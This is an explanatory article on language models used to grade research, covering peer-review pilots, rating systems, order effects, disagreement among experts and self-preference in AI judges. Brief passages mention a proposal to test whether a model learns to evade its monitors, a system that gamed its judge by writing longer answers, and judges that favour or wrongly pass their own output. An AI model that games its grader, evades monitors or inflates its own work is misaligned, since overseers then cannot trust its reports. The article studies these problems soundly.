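# Language models as judges of research quality: bias toward the familiar and the plausible

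## How language models grade research

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now grade scientific work as well as helping to write it. A user gives the model a paper or research proposal to score, or two to compare. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. Judges are fast and cheap, and their verdicts can affect which papers get a careful reading and which ideas get tested. But a judge's standards come largely from the text it was trained on, and researchers have begun to ask whether judges favour work that resembles that text, regardless of its quality. Such a tendency would be a bias, meaning a systematic error in scores that depends on some feature of the work other than its quality. Random error, by contrast, raises scores about as often as it lowers them.

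### Who uses judges, and for what

Peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers before publication, is short of reviewers. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which the organisers used an AI system to write one clearly labelled review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. This took under a day and cost less than a dollar a paper. Authors and reviewers who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, most clearly for finding technical errors, but thought the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues. The AI reviews included no scores or recommendations to accept or reject, and AAAI is keeping that rule for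 its next conference, where humans alone make the decisions.

Other organisers do ask models for grades. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page lists the papers submitted to a Stanford conference for AI-written research, each with scores from three AI reviewers on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Human reviewers also use models on their own initiative. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML, a machine learning conference with over 24,000 papers that year. Some reviewers were banned from using language models, while others were allowed limited help. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the respondents under the ban said they had used a model anyway. Which rules applied made almost no difference to the papers' scores, but a human reviewer's score at a large conference may now have been produced with a model's help.

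In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews of journal articles were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But a model that writes good critiques may still score papers unfairly, and a ranking needs scores. In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) had a model score 41 published economics articles on the same scale as 912 papers by AI agents. The AI papers came from an ongoing tournament in which a judge compares such papers with each other and with published work.

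Language models also act as judges inside systems that generate research ideas, where their verdicts can determine which ideas are tested. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, a system built on Gemini that produces hypotheses, criticises them and ranks them in a tournament. *CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a similar system for biology, in which a model compares pairs of hypotheses on their fit with the research goal, scientific quality, specificity about mechanism, novelty and testability. The top four in each round are then tested against patient data, so even a small bias in the judging can keep a good hypothesis near the cut-off from being tested in that round.

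### Marks and head-to-head verdicts

In rubric scoring, the judge marks a single work on stated criteria. Li's rubric has six criteria, each marked from 1 to 5. Identification strategy (how the study isolates cause from coincidence) counts for 25% of the total, econometric method and robustness for 20% each, data for 15%, and mechanism and writing for 10% each. For example, a hypothetical paper on whether free school breakfasts raise attendance might get 4 for identification, 3 for method, 4 for robustness, 5 for data, 2 for mechanism and 4 for writing, which gives a weighted average of 3.75.

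In pairwise comparison, the judge is given two works and picks the better one. Suppose two proposals would test whether a tutoring app helps pupils. Proposal A assigns the app to schools by lottery and compares exam results. Proposal B compares pupils who chose to use the app with pupils who did not. The judge picks A and adds that keener pupils may be more likely to download the app. Because it scores neither proposal, its verdict doesn't show whether A is excellent or only less bad than B.

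One reason to have models compare papers in pairs instead of marking them individually is that they tend to give all papers nearly the same mark. *From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 7,158 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, using the small model GPT-4o mini. On a scale from 1 to 10, most ratings fell around 6 and 7. Papers selected by rating averaged 11.4 citations, compared with 8.6 for papers selected at random, 20.0 for those selected by pairwise comparison and 19.4 for those selected by human reviewers. Citations are an imperfect measure of merit because they also reflect fashion and visibility, so a model that favours popular topics could select highly cited papers without judging their merit well.

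A cleaner test needs pairs in which one work has been deliberately made worse. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine learning papers, made a copy of each with a single planted flaw, and asked models which design was sounder. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse when it scored the two designs separately from 0 to 100 than when it saw them side by side. Claude Opus 5, the best at separate scoring, gave the sound design the higher mark 68.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Whether a model got a pair right under one method only weakly predicted whether it got that pair right under the other. So a bias measured under rubric scoring may differ in size under pairwise comparison, or may not exist at all.

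### From verdicts to ratings

Single verdicts do not make a ranking. Zhang and colleagues' 7,158 papers allow some 25.6 million pairings, and nobody wants to pay for them all. A tournament runs a sample of the comparisons and lets a rating system combine the results. The best-known such system is Elo, which comes from chess. Each paper has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the share of matches that paper A should win against paper B:

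E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb - Ra)/400))

Here Ra and Rb are the two ratings. If they are equal, E is 0.5. After each match the system changes A's rating by K × (S - E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that scales the change. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With K at 32, two papers that both start at 1200 move to 1216 and 1184 after A wins once. The formula then gives A about a 55% chance of winning the next match, so a second win earns A only 14.5 points. A paper loses more points when it loses to a lower-rated paper than when it loses to a higher-rated one.

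Zhang and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Elo rating system. It has the same curve on a different scale, but it fits all the verdicts at once instead of updating the ratings after each one.

Elo keeps one number per paper and, as *BEDD* (2023) points out in a comparison of rating systems, no estimate of how uncertain that number is. TrueSkill, a later system from Microsoft, keeps two numbers: a mean, which is the current best guess of the paper's strength, and an uncertainty. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025) gives the usual starting values, a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 25/3. Wins and losses move the mean, and results in line with expectation shrink the uncertainty. Papers are often ranked by the mean minus three uncertainties, which guards against a lucky streak in a few matches. Zampa (2026) describes this rule for the economics tournament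 in *Following the Crowd*. Under this rule, a new paper starts at zero. A paper with a mean of 32 and an uncertainty of 3 scores 23, and ranks below one with a mean of 30 and an uncertainty of 1, which scores 27.

Elo ratings do not correct for a judge's bias. A judge might compare two equally good papers, one on a familiar topic and one on an unfamiliar topic, and pick the familiar one 55% of the time. If the papers start with equal ratings, the Elo formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. The familiar paper wins more often than that, so its rating drifts upward. The drift stops when the predicted win rate matches the actual one, at a gap of 400 × log10(0.55/0.45), or about 35 points. If the judge picks the familiar paper 60% of the time, the gap settles at about 70 points.

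Running more matches makes the estimate of the gap more precise but does not remove the gap. After 100 matches between these two papers, with the familiar one winning 55, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about -33 to +106 points, so the papers might be equal. After 10,000 matches at the same win rate, the interval runs from about 28 to 42 points, and zero, the correct value, is well outside it. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with panels of judges that differ in reliability. When they pooled all the verdicts as if the judges were equally good, extra data narrowed the intervals around estimates that stayed wrong.

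A 35-point handicap matters little between papers of very different quality. If a fair judge would prefer the better paper 90% of the time, the handicap lowers that to 88%. But when two papers are close in quality, it can decide which one ranks higher. An unfamiliar paper that deserves to score 35 points above a familiar one would only tie with it.

The same arithmetic makes it harder to measure progress with ratings. Gottweis and colleagues tracked the Elo ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses across 203 research goals and found that they rose as the system spent more time computing. The ratings could have risen because the hypotheses improved or because they came to match the judge's preferences. Human evaluations give some support to the first explanation. On 11 biomedical problems, experts who did not know which system had written each hypothesis rated Co-Scientist's highest for novelty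 and impact.

### Order effects

A well-documented defect of pairwise comparison is that the verdict may change when the two works swap places. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 150,000 evaluations with 15 judges on chat and software tasks and concluded that the effect was not due to chance. Its size varied from judge to judge and depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge.

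Presentation order also affects how models judge research proposals. In Ebadian and colleagues' full set of 1,858 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound design in about 66% of single presentations, but it chose that design in both orders for only 43% of pairs. Its answer therefore depended on which design came first in nearly half the pairs. For the strongest models in the study, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, the answer depended on order in roughly one pair in six.

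The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and average the results. This works because each paper benefits once from any advantage of being shown first. The invented figures below are for two equally good papers, of which A is the more familiar.

| What sways the judge | A wins when shown first | A wins when shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first slot only | 60% | 40% | 50% |
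| Familiarity only | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Both | 65% | 45% | 55% |

Researchers differ on how to treat a pair when the judge's verdict changes with the order in which the two items are shown. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, a study of how models judge novelty, call the judge three times in each order and record an even split of the six votes as a tie. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) counts an answer as correct only if it is right in both orders. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, reports the flipped pairs separately, on the grounds that a flip shows the judge cannot resolve the comparison and that averaging would hide this.

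Two works can differ in quality even when a judge's choice between them flips with their order. Ebadian and colleagues looked at the pairs that a model got right in only one order, and had a second model check whether the stated reasons identified the planted flaw. For Opus 4.6, they did in 92% of cases, so the judge could find the flaw and still choose the flawed design when the order changed. A recorded tie is therefore weak evidence that two works are equally good.

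Order effects are easy to detect, because anyone can swap two texts and run the judge again. But a paper is equally familiar in either position, which is why the bottom two rows of the table have the same average. Researchers suspect that judges have three preferences that swapping does not affect. A judge may favour familiar wording or topics, which are already well represented in earlier text. It may favour conventional framing, with the question, method and claim in the field's usual form. It may also favour a plausible manner, scoring work that reads as convincing above equally sound work that does not.

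## What counts as bias when experts disagree

A judge that scores familiar or convincing work highly is biased only if the work deserved a lower score, and no answer key shows what score it deserved. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, suggests treating the correct score as the one that a large group of human experts would give, either their average score or their most common one. A judge is then biased if it tends to score some kinds of work higher or lower than those experts would.

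A judge is biased in this sense if its errors favour some kinds of paper over others. Suppose that experts would give each of 100 papers a 3 on a four-point scale, and that a judge gives 50 of them 3.5 and the other 50 2.5. The judge is half a point out on every paper, whichever papers get the high marks. It is biased only if the marks depend on the kind of paper, for example if the laboratory studies all get 3.5 and the surveys all get 2.5. Thelwall worries that a university using such scores to hire health researchers could appoint fewer people who run surveys. Human assessors have biases too, but these presumably differ from person to person and partly cancel out, whereas a single model making all the decisions would bias them in the same direction.

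Whether a judge counts as too harsh or too generous can depend on whether its mark is compared with the experts' average or their most common mark. If five of ten experts give a paper 4, two give it 2 and three give it 1, the most common mark is 4 and the average is 2.7. A judge that gives the paper 3 is too harsh compared with the most common mark but too generous compared with the average.

### When experts share a preference

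Averaging many experts' judgments removes individual quirks, but not a preference that most of the experts share. The UK's national assessment of university research, the Research Excellence Framework, may contain an example. Its experts mark articles from 1* to 4*, where 4* means world-leading. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Terms in journal articles associating with high quality*, compared the vocabulary of 122,331 articles with the marks they received. In several fields, articles that used terms from educational research or qualitative research (based on interviews or observation, for example, instead of measurement) tended to get lower marks.

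Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the researchers in these areas may be less competent, world-leading work may be harder to do there, or the experts may not value this kind of work. If either of the first two is right, a judge that gives interview studies lower marks is marking them correctly. If the third is right, Thelwall's definition would count a judge that copies the experts' prejudice as unbiased and one that marks the studies fairly as biased. The experts' marks are the only measure of quality in the data, so they can't show which reason is right. In 2026, Thelwall called it "perhaps a philosophical question" whether the low marks are a human bias.

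*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) goes further and argues that scientific judgement always involves values, and that the usual signals of research quality are poorly justified as general measures. It recommends that developers of AI review tools state what each signal is meant to show about quality for a particular decision. A funder that prefers safe projects and one that prefers risky, ambitious projects could reasonably rank the same proposals differently, so a score that is correct for one could be wrong for the other. Thelwall's definition is still usable if whoever applies it names the experts and the decision. But it measures distance from those experts' judgements, which is the same as distance from quality only if the experts have no shared bias.

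### Why scores alone cannot show bias

A simple equation makes the difficulty easier to see:

s = q + b·f + noise

Here s is the score a judge gives, q is the quality of the work, and f is how familiar its wording or topic is. The noise is random error that averages zero. The strength of the bias is b, the number of points the judge adds for each unit of familiarity, which is zero for an unbiased judge. The same equation works for other features. To study plausibility bias, for example, f would be how convincing the work sounds.

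Suppose a judge scores a large batch of proposals out of 10. Half are on a familiar topic (f = 1) and half on an unfamiliar one (f = 0). The familiar proposals average 6.5 and the unfamiliar ones 6.0. The invented figures below show three situations that would produce these averages.

| Situation | Quality of unfamiliar work | Quality of familiar work | Bias (b) | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
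| The judge is biased | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 and 6.5 |
| Familiar work is better | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.0 and 6.5 |
| Familiar work is worse and the judge is very biased | 6.0 | 5.7 | 0.8 | 6.0 and 6.5 |

The second situation is quite plausible, because people who work on a well-studied topic inherit tested methods, good data and a list of mistakes to avoid. Familiar work then scores higher because it was done better, which is a production-side effect. In the first situation, the judge adds the extra half point, which is a judge-side effect. The third situation could arise if earlier researchers had already answered a topic's best questions.

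Collecting more scores doesn't help. Suppose that average quality changes by c points for each unit of familiarity, so that q = a + c·f + u, where a is the average quality of unfamiliar work and u covers everything else that makes one proposal better than another. Putting this into the first equation gives:

s = a + (b + c)·f + u + noise

Comparing familiar with unfamiliar work therefore reveals only the sum of b and c. In the table, 0.5 + 0, 0 + 0.5 and 0.8 - 0.3 all give the same sum, 0.5. A million more proposals would let us estimate the sum very precisely, but not split it into b and c. Equal average scores wouldn't show that the judge is unbiased either, since a bias of 0.5 could cancel out a real quality gap of the same size in the other direction.

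Expert labels, meaning scores or preferences from human researchers, help separate bias from quality, because a paper's quality q is the same whoever does the scoring. If the experts' average score is q + h·f, where h is their own shared bias, then subtracting it from the judge's average score leaves (b - h)·f. This difference measures how much more the judge favours familiar work than the experts do, so it doesn't include any bias that both share. Thelwall similarly subtracted one language model's scores from another's and found that the two favoured different topics, so at least one of them must be biased, though the comparison can't show which.

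### How far researchers agree about proposals

Thelwall's standard calls for a large group of experts, but in practice the groups are small and their members often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much experts disagree about AI safety proposals. TASTE is a set of paired proposals for testing judges, built through Anthropic's Fellows Program.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues first gave it 93 proposals that human researchers had pitched to the programme and had it work out questions that might have prompted them. They added some questions of their own and kept 45. One was how to anticipate a scheming AI model's attacks when nobody has designed tests for them. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of automated filtering cut these to three per question, or 135 in all. One proposal for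 the question about attacks was to test whether a model gets better at evading its monitors after seeing records of its own work under those monitors.

Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them first read and scored the three proposals alone, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements for about an hour per five questions, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by checking whether each researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

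Across all levels of confidence, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after it. But where researchers reported strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after it. Combining two opinions doesn't seem to fully explain this, because averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57%. The 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, so even if these were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 56% to 80%. Part of the rise may also come from selection, because people are likely to feel confident about the easy cases, and keeping only those raises agreement without improving anyone's judgement.

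Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements from the researchers' discussions by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A careful conversation can fix problems like these. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment might settle. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and tractability (how feasible the project is) differently. No experiment can settle these differences in priorities, and averaging the researchers' scores produces a compromise between them.

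For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which a single researcher, with strong confidence after discussion, had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. To estimate how well a human would do, they took a score for each proposal from a researcher who had not discussed it with the one whose scores determined the correct answer, and checked whether the same proposal scored higher. It did in 77% of cases. Other ways of choosing which pairs to remove under the ten-appearance limit gave between 70% and 82%.

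Each label is still one person's opinion, and a single researcher supplied 38 of the 92. On 16 pairs, most of the scores from other researchers favoured the proposal labelled as worse. TASTE therefore tests whether a judge agrees with a few confident researchers rather than with the large group in Thelwall's definition.

### Where the models went wrong

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the researcher's preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst at 41%. Only Fable 5 scored above the range that guessing could easily produce, and only slightly. Even on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' scores backed the label, Fable 5 got only 64%, so disputed labels don't explain the poor results.

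The models' agreement with the researchers depended heavily on the instructions. In the main test, which asked each model to predict which proposal a particular researcher had preferred, Fable 5 got 60%, but it got only 46% when it did not see the scoring guide the researchers had used. When the models were asked instead which proposal they thought better, Fable 5 stayed at 60%, while Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose from 59% to 66% when it also saw examples of the researchers' past scores and comments. But models given such examples often justified their choices by noting which techniques a particular researcher liked, so a judge can agree more with its experts by learning their tastes without getting better at recognising good research.

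One clear failure was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for. The researchers' guide, which the models were also given, said to ignore this because all the proposals answered their questions well enough. Fit with the question was the main basis for only 5% of the models' written justifications when the two proposals came from different questions, compared with 42% when both came from the same question. With the question shown, Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the pairs from different questions but only 31% of the pairs from the same one.

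Baig and colleagues then hid the question from the judges. Across five leading models, average accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the same-question pairs and did not change on the other pairs. This is better evidence of bias than a gap in scores, because the proposals stayed the same and only the judge's information changed. However, there were only 18 same-question pairs, so 17 points amounts to about three pairs per model. Favoring proposals that fit the question counts as bias here only because the guide excluded fit as a criterion. A funder calling for proposals on a specific problem would want a judge to consider fit.

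The models were also sensitive to the order of the proposals. Swapping the two changed the probability that a model gave to its preferred one by an average of 4 points for Fable 5 and 25 for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. Some of this was randomness, since Qwen3.7-Max's answer moved by 16 points even when it was given the same pair again in the same order. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate (the correlation was -0.46), even though Baig and colleagues averaged the two orders before marking the answers, because averaging can't make up for a model's poor ability to tell which proposal is better.

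In the test most relevant to familiarity, Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. They then compared these ratings with the models' and the researchers' choices of the better proposal. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relation.

| The model's rating of | Correlation with its own choices | Correlation with researchers' choices |
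|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Novelty | -0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |
| Tractability | -0.44 to -0.28 | -0.42 to -0.29 |

The models mostly chose the proposal they rated as more important, but their importance ratings were a poor predictor of the researchers' preferences. Their novelty ratings predicted those preferences better but had almost no effect on the models' own choices. Both the models and the researchers tended to prefer the proposal that the models rated as harder to carry out.

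Under Thelwall's definition, a judge is biased against novel work if it ignores novelty when experts reward it. This is weaker than a preference for the familiar, which would make a judge tend to choose the less novel proposal. Only Opus 5, at -0.22, leaned that way. The test also has a limited range because Baig and colleagues favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones when filtering. They thought this improved quality at some cost to novelty, so very unfamiliar ideas may never have reached the researchers.

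The sample is also small. Even if the 92 pairs were independent, a correlation of 0.36 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.53. Some proposals appear in ten pairs, so the real uncertainty is greater. For Opus 4.8, the gap between novelty (0.51) and importance (0.09) as predictors of the researchers' choices is probably real. For Fable 5, the gap (0.36 and 0.23) could easily be chance. The novelty result may also partly reflect the taste of the researcher who supplied 38 of the labels. One model that saw this researcher's past scores described the researcher as marking down ideas that felt "well-trodden".

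### Evidence in the judges' favour

Other researchers have found language model judges that agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaScientist*, built a system that writes machine learning proposals and used a language model to score them. To check the scores, they had two human experts rate 50 proposals from nine systems on the same criteria, which included clarity, soundness and impact. The two experts' ratings correlated at 0.56, and the best three judges' ratings correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average.

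This comparison slightly favors the judges, because an average of two experts is less noisy than either expert alone and so is easier to agree with. A third expert whose scores correlated at 0.56 with those of each of the first two would correlate at about 0.63 with their average. The judges' correlation is a little lower than that, though with only 50 proposals the difference could be due to chance.

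This result is still much better than the one in TASTE, which was close to guessing. The tasks may explain some of the difference. Clarity and specificity can be judged from the text itself, whereas TASTE asked for a single verdict on whether a project was worth doing.

A judge's scores can correlate well with quality and still be biased, because the correlation measures overall accuracy. Suppose one judge adds random noise to the true quality of each proposal, and another adds no noise but gives extra points for familiarity, which is unrelated to quality here. If the noise and the familiarity points each vary as much as quality does, both judges' scores have a correlation of 0.71 with quality, but only the second judge consistently favours familiar work. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check which kinds of proposals each judge overrates.

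Liu and colleagues checked for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text that it or a related model wrote. They compared how each judge scored its own family's proposals with how the other judges scored them, and found almost no self-preference in their main judge, Qwen3.6-27B. But they compared the judges only with other language models, so a preference that all the judges share would not show up.

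During training, Liu and colleagues tried rewarding part of their system whenever a judge preferred its ideas to a human reference. The system's answers became longer and more elaborate and its reward rose sharply, so they suspected that the judge was rewarding length regardless of substance. They went back to scoring each idea against a fixed rubric, which gave stable results. A judge that works well on ordinary proposals may do worse once a system learns to get high scores from it.

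The most striking evidence in favour of language models comes from King and Worthington, who compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays outside experts well, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high in quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5, another company's model, compared the reviews without being told who had written them. It picked the AI review every time. The AI reviews also contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones, and no invented sources.

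One objection is that the judge, GPT-5.5, was an AI. King and Worthington acknowledge that models can prefer text by other models, and that fluent but generic reviews can get better scores than they deserve. GPT-5.5 also made its overall choice from the two reviews alone, so it could not check them against the paper. In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, Dolan (2026) describes a later check in which the judge saw the paper and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the result also held when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style.

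Human judges mostly agreed. Three former editors of leading journals each compared the same ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, without knowing that one in each pair came from an AI, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. This is the best answer to the objection, although it rests on only ten pairs. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports a further criticism that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. If so, a confident, well-organised review might have swayed them much as it might sway an AI judge. Erz also says that almost all the papers were quantitative, so the result may not apply to the kind of research that got lower marks in the UK assessment.

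Another experiment shows why the human check matters. Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, took 44 economics meta-analyses (studies that combine earlier results) and asked their authors to rank three AI reports on their own paper by usefulness. Authors who remembered their journal's human referee report usually ranked it first and never last. Three AI judges almost always ranked it last. The authors knew which report was human and may have remembered it favorably, so this is weaker evidence of the reports' quality than the editors' blind test. But the AI judges also disagreed with the authors about the AI reports. The authors preferred one that a model had written in a single pass, while Gemini, the only judge unrelated to the models that wrote the reports, preferred one produced by several AI agents in debate.

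King and Worthington had reviews rated, but did not test whether a model can grade papers. As Turner points out, helping authors improve a paper is a different job from helping an editor decide what to publish. A reviewer can list ten real problems without deciding how much they matter, but a judge has to weigh them against the paper's strengths and against other papers. A preference for familiar work could affect the score at that step. A model could write the better review of an unfamiliar paper and still score the paper too low.

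## Predictable wording and the preference for machine-written text

An unfamiliar paper could score too low just because of its wording. Language models learn by predicting text, and some sentences are much easier to predict than others. If a judge gives higher marks to predictable text, a paper full of a field's stock phrases will score higher than an equally good one with original wording. Papers written by language models would gain the most, since their wording tends to be easy for other models to predict.

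### How to measure predictability

A language model works through a text from left to right and gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Perplexity turns the probabilities of the words that did come next into a single number:

PPL = exp(-(log p1 + log p2 + ... + log pN) / N)

Here N is the number of words, p1 is the probability the model gave to the first word, p2 the probability it gave to the second, and so on. The logarithms are natural.

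For example, a model might give the four words of the sentence "Exercise lowers blood pressure" probabilities of 1/16, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2. The natural logarithms are about -2.77, -1.39, -0.69 and -0.69, which average -1.39. The perplexity is exp(1.39), or 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words at every step.

If the sentence is changed to "Exercise lowers blood viscosity" and the model gives "viscosity" a probability of 1/512, the perplexity rises from 4 to 16, although the new sentence is just as short and grammatical. The calculation doesn't depend on whether either sentence is true. A model trained on many papers about blood flow would give "viscosity" a higher probability, so the perplexity would be lower.

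### Why a judge might reward predictable text

Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training text, so similar text has low perplexity. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity too, because the model mostly picks words it rates as likely. If a judge favours text with lower perplexity, it will favour its own writing as a side effect. This self-preference would be a form of familiarity bias, and the judge would favour equally predictable writing by anyone else just as much.

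It is uncertain whether predictability leads to a better verdict, because predicting a word and grading a paper are different tasks. A model could assign a text low probability and still rate it highly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer two reasons the tasks might be linked. Low-probability text may come from subjects the judge handles poorly. Developers also train models on answers that people liked, which lowers the perplexity of similar text.

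Some preference for predictable text could be justified, because garbled sentences and misused terms are also unpredictable. A useful test therefore has to measure whether model judges reward predictability more than people do.

### The first tests

In 2024, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara reported a link between low perplexity and high scores in judges that score one text at a time. Wataoka and colleagues, whose paper first appeared later that year, studied pairwise comparison using 33,000 chatbot conversations in which a person had seen answers from two models and either voted for one or called a tie.

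Of eight models tested for self-preference, GPT-4 showed the most. As a judge, it agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 Turbo just gave a list, while GPT-4 first explained that a language model can't see the user's surroundings. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 chose its own answer.

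The gap of 52 percentage points between the two agreement rates is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs and individual votes are noisy. Suppose GPT-4's answer was better in 95% of pairs and voters picked the better answer 90% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 32% of the votes against it, a gap of 67 points without any bias.

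The perplexity test avoids some of this trouble because it compares judges with people directly. Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, then checked how often the judge and the human voters picked the first answer in each group. They could calculate perplexity for six of the eight judges. Four of these favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and so did several newer Llama models from Meta. In the same four judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference exists because models prefer familiar text.

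One of the judges tested, oasst-pythia-12b, fits this conclusion badly. It favoured predictable answers more than people did and found its own answers more predictable than those of other models, so it should have overrated its own answers. Instead, it slightly underrated them. GPT-4, whose behaviour most needed explaining, was missing from the test because its perplexity values were unavailable. Predictable answers may also differ from surprising ones in length, layout and tone, so the judges could have been responding to any of these.

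### How much of self-preference is familiarity

If familiar wording causes self-preference, then changing the wording should weaken it. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. They measured self-preference as the share of pairs in which a judge picked its own answer, minus the share in which the verdict of other strong models favored that answer. When the small model Llama-3.1-8B judged its answers against those of a larger Llama, rewriting both in an "attractive" style cut this difference from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a humorous style cut it from 8.4 to 5.9 points.

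Rewriting removed about 60% of the self-preference in one case and 30% in the other. Predictability may not explain the whole reduction, because rewriting also hides habits of layout and phrasing by which a judge might recognise its own work. The remaining self-preference may come from content, such as facts or arguments the judge would have chosen itself.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared answers of similar perplexity without changing their wording. They had 12 models answer the same prompts and then grade one another's answers, one pass-or-fail criterion at a time. In two of their three tests, a program could check every criterion, such as whether code gives the right output. In the third, on health advice, a vote of five models served as the answer key.

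They measured self-preference by dividing the rate at which a judge passed criteria that its own answers had failed by the judge's average rate for answers from unrelated models. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

For the nine judges whose perplexity they could calculate, Pombal and colleagues then looked only at the quarter of answers most predictable to each judge. If familiarity explained the whole effect, the ratio for these answers should be 1. They also asked each judge whether it had written each answer, and calculated separate ratios for the judge's own answers that it recognised and those it did not.

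| Test | Ratio among the most predictable answers (95% interval) | Ratio when the judge recognised its answer | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Health advice | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Following instructions | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03) | 1.16 | 1.09 |

Only the coding test shows much self-preference among the most predictable answers. The health test had little self-preference to explain, as the nine judges' overall ratios ranged from 0.71 to 1.16. Even the ratio of 1.48 may partly reflect familiarity, because the most predictable quarter of answers is a broad group and the judge's own answers could still be the most predictable ones in it. We can't tell what share of self-preference familiarity explains without an overall ratio for the same nine judges to compare with the 1.48.

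Recognition separates the coding results more sharply, but it is hard to disentangle from familiarity because a judge may recognise its own text by how predictable it is. Recognition could also result from the misjudgment, if a judge that mistakes faulty code for correct code is more inclined to claim it as its own.

Another possibility is that a model makes the same mistake about a problem when grading code as when writing it. It would then pass its own faulty code without favouring its own writing. This might help to explain the study's most extreme result, in which GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the coding tests that its own code had failed, compared with an average of 2% for code by unrelated models. The gap narrowed but mostly remained when Pombal and colleagues compared pieces of code that were about equally hard to grade. Shared mistakes would matter for research too, since a judge could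 miss the flaws that a related model tends to put into a proposal.

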